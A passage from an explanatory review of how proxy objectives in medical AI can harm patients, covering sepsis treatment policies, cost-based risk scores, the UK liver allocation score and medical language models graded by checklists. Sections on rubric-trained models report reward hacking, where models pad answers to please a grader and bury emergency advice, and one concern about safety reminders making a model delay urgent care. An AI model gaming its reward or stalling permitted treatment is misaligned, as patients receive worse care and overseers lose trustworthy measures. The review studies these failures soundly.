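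Leaving past treatment out of the patient's state had an even larger effect. The main model then recommended a vasopressor at every step, whereas doctors gave none at 84% of steps. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model does this because harm from these treatments builds up. Doctors are reluctant to give more to patients who have already had a great deal, and those patients also tend to do worse. Without the treatment history, the software can learn only that patients who receive less treatment at a given step have poorer outcomes. The reward may count a death from accumulated treatment, but the software cannot link that death to the earlier doses.

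Four-hour steps remain standard despite these problems. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours in the same 18,377 stays. One- and two-hour steps gave the most stable results overall. Policies learned with two-hour steps had an estimated survival of 95% to 96% when tested on data in one- or two-hour steps, compared with 94% under the doctors, but the uncertainty was about as large as the difference. The learned policies still chose very different doses from the doctors'.

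Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, tested the effect of time steps in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the true result was known and decisions about insulin came at irregular times. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the treatment that had generated its training data. But tests on the same processed records had predicted that policies trained on two- or four-hour steps would do 1.5 to 3 times as well as that treatment.

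Real hospital records helped explain why. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell into the same interval, processing reversed their apparent order more than 70% of the time, so a high reading that had prompted the insulin looked like a result of it. The simulator may exaggerate the damage, because its decision times were random, while real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. The reward in this experiment penalized dangerous glucose levels, so the failure came from distorted data and would have occurred even if the objective had left out nothing important.

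### What a survival reward leaves out

More patients would improve an estimate based on six survivors. Better records of how ill patients were, or a randomized trial, would address confounding. Fixing both problems would still leave any harm that the reward does not count.

A survival reward does count a side effect that kills the patient before the count stops, at 90 days or at the end of the hospital stay. It ignores what happens to those who live:

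- Vasopressors can cut off the blood supply to fingers, toes or the gut, which is called ischaemia. Survivors may need an amputation or bowel surgery. No study appears to have measured this under a learned policy.
- Excess fluid can collect in the lungs and other tissues. Ji and colleagues judged that the recommended doses would probably have raised this risk for the woman recovering from heart surgery, but she never received them. No study appears to have measured fluid overload in patients treated under a learned policy.
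- Survivors of sepsis may be weak, confused or dependent on others for months or years. No study appears to have followed patients treated under a learned policy to see whether they had more or less disability.
- Some patients prefer comfort to further aggressive treatment. Ji and colleagues describe a man with advanced lung cancer who moved to comfort care and died soon afterwards. The model predicted that he would survive in every simulation, and its reward had no term for comfort.

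Direct measurements are rare because such policies have hardly ever been used to treat patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, published between 2016 and 2026, of policies learned from health records. Only three tested their policies in a prospective trial with patients, and 45 relied entirely on past records.

The AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors give, so following it could cause more ischaemia but less fluid overload. Komorowski and colleagues stress that most of the extra vasopressor would be at low doses, which should limit the danger. In terms of the calculation for the hypothetical clinic, b could be positive for ischaemia and negative for fluid overload, but no one appears to have estimated either value.

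### Newer rewards

Many recent systems reward more than survival. *medR* (2026) describes three standard reward designs for sepsis: survival alone, changes in the SOFA score, and a mixture of the two. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its reward on SOFA because the score summarizes several organs and gives feedback throughout treatment. *medDreamer* (2025) combines survival with changes in SOFA and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

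These rewards capture some harms that a survival reward misses. SOFA includes a measure of how well the lungs supply oxygen, so it may reflect fluid in the lungs. Lactate can rise when part of the gut loses its blood supply. Neither measures disability after discharge or directly measures damage to fingers and toes.

Adding terms also creates new ways to get the reward wrong. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives 15 points for survival and −15 for death, and penalizes breaking treatment guidelines. At each step, a one-point rise in SOFA subtracts 0.125 points, and a change of x in lactate adds −2 × tanh(x), a function that levels off for large changes. If lactate is in its usual units, a rise of 1 lowers the reward by about 1.5 points, as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA.

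Because the lactate term levels off, it can also reward a sharp rise in lactate followed by a gradual fall. If lactate jumps by 4 in one step, the software loses 2 points. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps, the software gains about 6. Lactate is back where it started, but the term has added about 4 points. It is unknown whether any learned policy exploits this.

The choice of reward can also affect which measurements the software uses. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) rewards improvements in SOFA, sets a safety limit on lactate, and selects measurements that correlate strongly with SOFA to represent the patient's state. A harm unrelated to SOFA could then be missing from both the reward and the state. Adding that harm to the reward later might not be enough, because the software would have little information about which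 patients were at risk.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting the harms that survivors suffer. The researchers used a language model to read hospital discharge summaries and rate each patient's course from 1 to 5. Patients who died score 1 or 2. Survivors score 3 if they have severe unresolved complications, 4 if they recover partially, with significant illness or functional limitations, and 5 if they recover well. The researchers then used 25,370 intensive care stays to train a reward function to rank patients' courses in the same order.

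In tests on past records, the resulting policies were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, while mortality was similar to that under policies trained on more conventional rewards. This suggests that a broader reward can improve recovery without reducing survival, although confounding could affect these comparisons too. The ratings also depend on what doctors chose to record, and a discharge summary omits disabilities that become apparent only after the patient goes home.

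## Risk scores that predict a stand-in for patients' needs

Unlike the learned policies for sepsis, a risk score can determine who receives scarce care at all, because only the highest-ranked patients get it. Even if the score predicts its target very accurately, the patients with the greatest need can still miss out.

### Why small errors matter at a cut-off

Suppose a program has 30 places for 1,000 patients and admits the 30 with the highest scores. Errors far from the cut-off do no harm, because a patient who ranks 600th instead of 400th is not admitted either way. But when an error lifts someone over the cut-off, a patient with greater need loses the place.

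Random errors spread this harm across all patients. An error that mainly affects one group is worse, and its effect grows as the cut-off gets stricter. In the table, two groups have the same normal distribution of needs, but the score understates the second group's needs by 0.3 standard deviations.

| First group above the cut-off | Second group above the cut-off | Second group's chance relative to the first's |
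|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 76% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 57% |
| 3% | 1.5% | 49% |

If the second group makes up an eighth of all patients, the correlation between score and need is still above 0.99. The score would look almost perfect in a validation study, but at the strictest cut-off it halves the second group's chance of a place.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many US health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. They use commercial software to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, this software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

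The software used one year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

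But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, while white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

This happened because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including difficulty with transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination, and Black patients' lower trust in the health care system. Because of this gap, a model that predicts cost accurately will understate how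 ill Black patients are.

To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it, until those nearest the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could achieve this, because the swaps used each patient's actual illnesses in the year the software was predicting.

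In a second experiment, closer to what a developer could do, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
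| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for the program. The selected patients also accounted for almost as much of the avoidable cost, which care management is meant to reduce. The cut-off was the same for both targets, so the choice of target caused the difference. Predicting total cost kept some Black patients out because the program took only the highest-scoring patients, so both the target and the cut-off contributed to the harm.

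The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to make the score predict a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess to 7,758.

The study did not follow the patients who missed out on the program, so it does not show how much their health suffered. The researchers' checks ruled out a large effect of the program on measures such as blood pressure within the same year. Any substantial harm from exclusion would therefore have to appear later or in other outcomes. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need. Patients who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses, in which case the study understates the gap.

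### A liver score that stops counting at five years

In the UK, a score helps decide who receives a donated liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* began in 2018 and is meant to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list. For livers donated after brain death, the scheme ranks most adults by their Transplant Benefit Score, which is the patient's predicted survival with the transplant minus their predicted survival without it. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

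Both predictions stop at five years. The developers chose this limit because longer follow-up data were not readily available, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The table shows the effect of this limit on two invented patients.

| Predicted years of life | Patient aged 65 | Patient aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
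| Next five years, without a transplant | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Next five years, with a transplant | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| **Gain that the score counts** | **3.7** | **2.1** |
| Whole life, without a transplant | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Whole life, with a transplant | 12 | 30 |
| **Gain over the whole life** | **11.3** | **27.4** |

The older patient ranks higher, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the second row is close to 4.5 for almost everyone. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant. Young patients tend to survive longer without one, which lowers their scores.

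A patient group pointed out this problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who discovered by accident that the score existed. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. The specialist's claim was therefore too strong, but these figures do not show whether young patients received fewer livers than they would have if the score had counted their whole lives.

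The target is the main cause of the age effect, and offering livers only to the patients with the highest scores adds to it. There were 781 patients on the waiting list in NHS Blood and Transplant's report for 2024/25. According to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the median donor's liver was offered to only two named patients. A patient whose score is slightly too low may therefore wait a long time for an offer.

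### Patients with cancer, and the revisions

The score disadvantaged patients with liver cancer for a different reason. Attia, Rowe, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, showed that it predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. The patient with cancer therefore had a smaller predicted benefit from a transplant. For about the first three years the score was in use, patients with cancer rarely received livers through it.

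The developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different sources of data. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. This was an estimation error that a perfect prediction of five-year survival would have avoided. It became serious because only patients near the top of the list received offers. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* describes an alternative that uses a single model for both groups.

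According to NHS Blood and Transplant, its liver advisory group agreed in November 2019 to review cancer patients' access to transplants, but the revised estimates took effect only in October 2022. In May 2023 it also removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the models for patients without cancer. Neither revision lifted the five-year limit.

In April 2025, seven patient organizations asked for a review of the limit in a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They argued that longer follow-up data now exist and that the score should also count quality of life on the waiting list. One patient had waited more than three years and, by the second year, could do little but nap on the sofa. Another had planned suicide. A score based only on survival gives no weight to such suffering and may lengthen the wait for patients who are miserable but unlikely to die soon. In late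 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant was still evaluating changes arising from its formal review.

### How good care made asthma look safe

A score can also mislead because its target depends on the care past patients received. In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one program learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

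The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The models predicted death under the care that patients had received, but the hospital needed to know who would die without that care. For example, suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 11% of other patients die. The model would estimate the asthma patients' risk at 5% and recommend sending them home, where 20% would die.

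The most accurate models were neural networks, which find complex patterns that people cannot easily read. On one set of records, their discrimination was 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each characteristic a visible weight, scored 0.77. The researchers still rejected the neural networks. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they could not tell what similar mistakes remained. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective.

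Caruana and colleagues later showed that this worry was reasonable. They analyzed 14,199 of the patients with a newer method that graphs each characteristic's effect. The method was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and it again made asthma look protective. It also made chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain look protective, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports the same problem with heart disease, and notes that the rules from the 1990s had not revealed the problems with chest pain or heart disease.

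A doctor can delete the asthma graph, which only makes asthma neutral, or redraw it to show a higher risk, but the records contain little information about how high the risk would be without intensive care. Mistakes are also not always visible in a readable model. The UK liver score used ordinary regression models, but no single coefficient showed the cancer error because it arose from differences between two models. Researchers had to run simulated patients through both to see it.

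The danger in the pneumonia study came entirely from the outcome the model was trained to predict. Even a moderate cut-off could have harmed asthma patients by sending them home. No patients were harmed, because the researchers noticed the pattern before a trial began.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

If a hospital had sent asthma patients home, many would have died despite their low scores, and the model would have become visibly less accurate. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example, by contrast, withholding treatment makes the model look more accurate.

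The table illustrates that example with invented numbers for 100 patients in each group. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours and makes no difference for those with slow-growing tumours. The model predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours will survive and those with fast-growing tumours will die.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital treats only slow-growing tumours |
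|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Share of survivors for whom the model predicted survival | 70/110 = 64% | 70/90 = 78% |
| Share of deaths that the model predicted | 60/90 = 67% | 80/110 = 73% |
| Discrimination | 0.65 | 0.75 |

For a model with only two possible predictions, discrimination is the average of the two percentages. It rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because 20 more patients die. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, some harmful policies increased discrimination by more than 0.1, even though the treatment helped patients on average.

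The choice of target caused all 20 of these deaths. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would also have halved the number of treatments, but 110 patients would have survived instead of 90. Selection at the extreme did not contribute, because the cut-off divided the patients in half.

The extra deaths would have a different cause if radiotherapy raised survival by 20 percentage points in both groups. Treating only slow-growing tumours would still reduce the number of survivors from 110 to 90 and improve the model's discrimination. But treating only fast-growing tumours would also leave 90 survivors, so the deaths would result from treating fewer people, not from choosing the wrong ones. Better discrimination therefore does not show which cause is responsible.

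Doctors sometimes treat patients with a poor outlook less aggressively. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is intended to spare such patients futile treatment, but they do not show that the score has harmed anyone. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. Even if the technology improves enough to save these patients, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer gives them ECMO.

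This loss of information can occur even when a prediction doesn't change any patient's outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that some predictions affect only how an outcome comes about. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient who would have died anyway, the death appears to confirm the prediction but isn't evidence that it was right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That would keep a model from learning from its own effects, but only if hospitals recorded which decisions the predictions had influenced. It would also reduce the amount of recent data on patients whom doctors had stopped treating.

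### Whether a flawed score still beats human judgment

A defender of these scores could reply that people also choose badly, so a flawed proxy may still be an improvement. Obermeyer and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They compared the patients enrolled in the care-management program, 1.3% of their sample, with those whom other rules would have chosen for the same number of places.

| Rule | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those chosen |
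|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 3.3% | 19.2% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| Highest predicted cost | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions | 7.6% | 29.2% |

Enrolling the patients with the highest predicted cost would have covered over 40% more illness than actual enrollment did, but would have included slightly fewer Black patients. Actual enrollment covered no more illness than a random choice among patients with similar scores would have.

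Actual enrollment is an imperfect measure of unaided judgment, because doctors had information from the software and enrollment also depended on administrative rules, such as where patients received primary care. Doctors may also have considered who was likely to benefit, which a count of illnesses does not measure. The model in the last row has an advantage too, because it is evaluated on the quantity it was trained to predict. Even so, using a better target improved the result more than replacing actual enrollment with predicted cost did.

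The liver score replaced regional systems that ranked patients by the severity of their disease, so it too did not replace unaided judgment. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes simulations in which allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life. Narayanan and colleagues criticize the score but accept that it saves more lives than the old system. They suspect that the improvement came from measuring urgency better, or from sharing livers nationally, rather than from predicting survival after a transplant.

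The scheme's own figures are less clear. In the three years before it began, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, though the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted part of that period. Survival a year after transplant has not changed significantly. These percentages count a death at 30 the same as a death at 65, so they cannot show how many years of life patients have lost because of the five-year limit.

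## Language models that recommend care

A language model writes its advice word by word, and the reader usually sees only one answer, whereas a risk score ranks patients and a sepsis policy ranks doses. Selection by score happens before the reader sees the answer, at up to three points. Developers train the model on graded answers. Some systems generate several answers and keep the one that scores best. Hospitals and patients also choose between products, often by how the products score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions.

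| Where selection acts | What competes | What the score typically counts | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Ways of answering | Items on a checklist | False statements, needless tests, urgent advice buried in a long answer |
| Sampling | Several answers to one question | Estimated survival | Side effects and disability among survivors |
| Choice of product | Whole systems | Correct exam answers or diagnoses | Missing advice, complications of tests |

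### Training on checklists

No automatic check can establish whether medical advice is good, so developers often grade answers with a rubric, a checklist of criteria written for each question. One criterion might be that the answer tells the patient to call an ambulance, and another that it mentions drinking enough water. A second language model, the grader, decides which criteria the answer meets. If sᵢ is 1 when the answer meets criterion i and 0 when it does not, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight, the usual reward is

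Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with this reward. They scored its answers on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, in two ways. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, much like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practicing clinicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

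| | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on the same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Trained on rewritten groups that also name disqualifying mistakes | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The damage came early. When the researchers repeated the training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8.

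Training on the sum made the answers about four times as long. The trained model's reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the clinicians' criteria. In another answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

To see what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, and adding a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3 points. Rephrasing an answer moved the reward by about a point, so the last two changes had practically no effect.

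When a score is the sum of the criteria met, an answer can make up for missing a vital criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a checklist has five criteria about urgent care and five about care at home, all with equal weight. A short answer that meets only the five urgent criteria scores 5 out of 10, while a long answer that omits "go to hospital now" and one item of home care scores 8. If a group earns points only when the answer meets all five of its criteria, the short answer still scores 5 but the long one scores 0. Grouping the criteria this way recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without rewording them, whereas making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none.

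The untrained model may have scored high on appropriateness partly because its answers were cautious and left out most of the detail. But adding detail did not require the drop in appropriateness. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate a set of example answers, both appropriateness and coverage rose, with appropriateness reaching 66.3.

### Grading errors and missing criteria

Training can lower the quality of answers because the grader makes mistakes or because the checklist omits something important. For the clinic with 20 regimens, these correspond to errors in the blood pressure estimates and falls that the software does not count. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes by training a model on medical questions with either a weak or a strong grader. They checked the grading with a panel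 of three more capable models.

Every 25 steps, a panel of three models checked the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Under the weak grader, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong grader, it was still rising when training ended, at 0.316.

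The weak grader's results imply that its error grows as the model learns which answers the grader overrates. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias in the scores moves a whole curve up or down but cannot make measured quality rise while true quality falls.

The strong grader did not solve the problem of missing criteria. The panel models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions when given the checklist, but without it they preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. The table shows how training with the strong grader changed their ratings, which range from 1 to 7.

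| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether they were correct or avoided unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance explains the result, because listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. They did not test this explanation by changing the balance, and they trained only once with each grader.

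Neither study provides clinical evidence, because language models judged the answers and no patient acted on them. However, the researchers compared their judges with human experts, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that the judges agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other. Another limitation is that the trained models were much smaller than the leading commercial models, so the size of the decline may be different in those.

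### Choosing among proposed doses

Selection can also happen after training. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that makes the same four-hourly sepsis decisions as the AI Clinician. A language model trained to imitate doctors proposes doses of fluid and vasopressor. The system draws eight proposals, some of which may be identical. A separate value function, trained on past records, estimates how good each proposal is for the patient's survival, and the system recommends the highest-rated one.

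The number of proposals, N, controls the optimization pressure. If the language model proposes a certain dose with probability p, and the value function ranks that dose above all others, the system recommends it whenever it appears at least once among the proposals. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Proposals drawn | How often the system recommends a top-ranked dose that the language model proposes 5% of the time |
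|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 100 | 99% |

The optimizer's curse applies here. If the dose ranks first only because the value function overrates it, a system that draws eight proposals would recommend it almost seven times as often as the language model alone would.

The design limits this in two ways. A dose that doctors hardly ever give is unlikely to be among eight proposals. The system also favors doses for which the value function's two estimates are roughly the same. But both estimates come from the same records, so confounding could bias them toward the same wrong value.

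Pei and colleagues tested the system with off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared under a different treatment policy. They scored survival as 1 and death as −1, with a small discount for time. For 500 patients, the system's estimated value was 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the doctors' treatment. The difference was 0.214 (95% confidence interval, 0.091 to 0.300).

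This gain is hard to believe. Without the discount, a value of 0.881 would mean about six deaths per 100 patients, but 15 per 100 actually died. Like the AI Clinician's score, the estimate relies mainly on patients whose doctors gave the recommended doses. In effect, it rests on about two of the 500 patients, and one patient carries two-thirds of the weight. A second method, based on a fitted model of outcomes, gave a smaller advantage of 0.685 to 0.567. At a hospital in Beijing, the estimated gain was 0.058, and the confidence interval included zero.

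Without the preference for doses on which the two estimates agree, the system's estimated value was 1.022, above the maximum of 1 for a policy that saved everyone. The optimizer's curse may have contributed, but other causes are possible. The same method gave random dosing a value of −1.498, below the possible minimum.

Like the simplest sepsis policies, the system measures success only by survival. In one example from the paper, it recommends continuing to give a large volume of fluid to a patient who has already received a lot and whose blood pressure and lactate are normal. A hypothetical reviewer cuts the fluid from the highest level to the lowest one above zero. After the system chooses each dose, a language model writes an explanation for the recommendation, but Pei and colleagues warn that this explanation does not describe how the system made its choice.

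### Choosing a product by its benchmark score

Buyers who compare AI medical assistants by exam results need to know whether those results also predict safety. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to test this in *First, do NOHARM*. They started from 100 cases in which primary care doctors had asked Stanford specialists for advice, and listed 4,249 possible recommendations, such as ordering a test or starting a drug.

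Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, based on whether its benefits outweighed its harms and how serious the harm from a wrong decision would be. An answer can do harm by recommending an inappropriate action or by omitting a necessary one. In the 2026 version, an error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave it the most serious rating. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. A stronger answer recommended cancelling the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergist, while a weaker one recommended giving her other drugs first and then infusing the next dose more slowly.

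| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with potential for severe harm, best to worst system | 9% to 22% | 2.9% to 24.6% |
| Severe errors that were omissions | 77% | More than 80% |
| Cases with potential for severe harm if the advice is always to do nothing | 29% | 37% |

Every system was therefore safer than doing nothing, and most severe errors were failures to recommend something necessary. These figures describe what could happen if a clinician treated each answer as complete advice, not how often patients were injured. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it, so the share of omissions may be somewhat too high.

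Other benchmarks predicted safety moderately at best. In the 2025 version, which covered 31 models, the safety score had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. The safety score did not correlate significantly with MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 31 models on a benchmark scores on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between benchmark score and safety is 0.6, that model's safety is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing by such a benchmark therefore tends to reduce harm, the opposite of what the hypothesis about optimization pressure predicts. But this calculation applies only to choosing among existing models, not to training new ones to raise the benchmark score.

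Wu and colleagues tested their own benchmark to see how easily a developer could inflate a score. They gave one model the published cases and expert recommendations, and trained another on them. Both models scored almost perfectly on those cases but clearly worse on the 70% of the cases that the researchers had kept private. None of the products they evaluated showed this pattern.

The benchmark also shows why a grader should not reward only caution or only completeness. Systems that avoided doubtful recommendations tended to miss more of the necessary ones, and safety was highest at a moderate level of caution.

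Comparing many systems can also lead to the optimizer's curse. In the 2025 version, the best five teams of three models that reviewed one another's answers scored 8 points higher on safety than the best five single models. But the researchers tried more than 100 teams of two or three models and only 31 single models, so the teams had more chances to produce a high score. Each team was also more likely than a single model to rank in the top quarter, which the larger number of teams does not explain. In the 2026 version, teams did not always do better, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer.

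The choice of grader affects which product wins. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different language models used as graders hardly agreed on absolute scores. Wu and colleagues gave their grader the narrower task of deciding whether an answer contained a particular action, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

The person who reads the answer makes the final selection. In a randomized study for the 2026 version, 101 physicians wrote treatment plans for six cases each, with and without AI. Access to AI improved their plans, but they left out many of the assistant's appropriate recommendations.

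### Diagnosis on a test budget

Microsoft's MAI-DxO takes into account the cost of tests as well as the accuracy of the diagnosis. It simulates a panel of doctors who ask questions, order tests and debate the possibilities before making a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results in October, alongside a paper in *Science*. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

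This is a large advantage in diagnosis, although specialists would usually handle the hardest cases in practice. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that physicians without reference materials got 22% of these 304 cases right. According to the article, Microsoft says the system cut the estimated cost of diagnosis to between a third and a half of what it is with existing systems.

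The cases were simulations, so the results do not include complications of tests, such as bleeding from a biopsy or a reaction to the dye used in a scan. Counting the cost of tests probably prevents some of these harms by discouraging unnecessary ones, but a test's price is a poor measure of its danger. A CT scan often costs less than an MRI scan, but only the CT scan exposes the patient to ionizing radiation.

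The hard cases cannot measure overdiagnosis either. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real abnormality that would never have troubled the patient, and it often leads to needless treatment. Each published case has an expected diagnosis, and the system succeeds by finding it. Measuring overdiagnosis would require including people who are better off without a diagnosis and recording what happened to them afterwards. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes.

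### Reminding a model about safety

A hospital that cannot retrain a model can still change the instructions it gives the model. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment led by Mount Sinai, a New York health system, and published in *Communications Medicine*. Researchers gave 20 open models prepared cases with unsafe instructions and asked them to choose between potentially harmful and safe actions. Short reminders encouraged the models to verify a request or refer it to someone else if it conflicted with safety.

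The reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% overall, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The experiment produced more than ten million outputs from only 601 cases. Of these cases, 501 were variants of 50 templates, and the other 100 came from a database of hospital records. The results differed between the two kinds of case, so the overall rate depends partly on the proportion of each.

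The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers ran the same case ten times under the same conditions, all ten answers fell into the same category only 80.4% of the time. Some of the remaining sets of ten included both safe and potentially harmful choices, so a hospital that tests each case once could miss a dangerous answer.

The experiment did not measure injuries, treatment outcomes or how often harmful decisions occur in a working hospital. The rate of harmful choices also does not show how often a reminder would make a model question a safe, urgent order. If a nurse had to wait for a second opinion before giving an antibiotic for sepsis, the patient could get worse while the model's safety score improved.

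## What tests on past records can reveal

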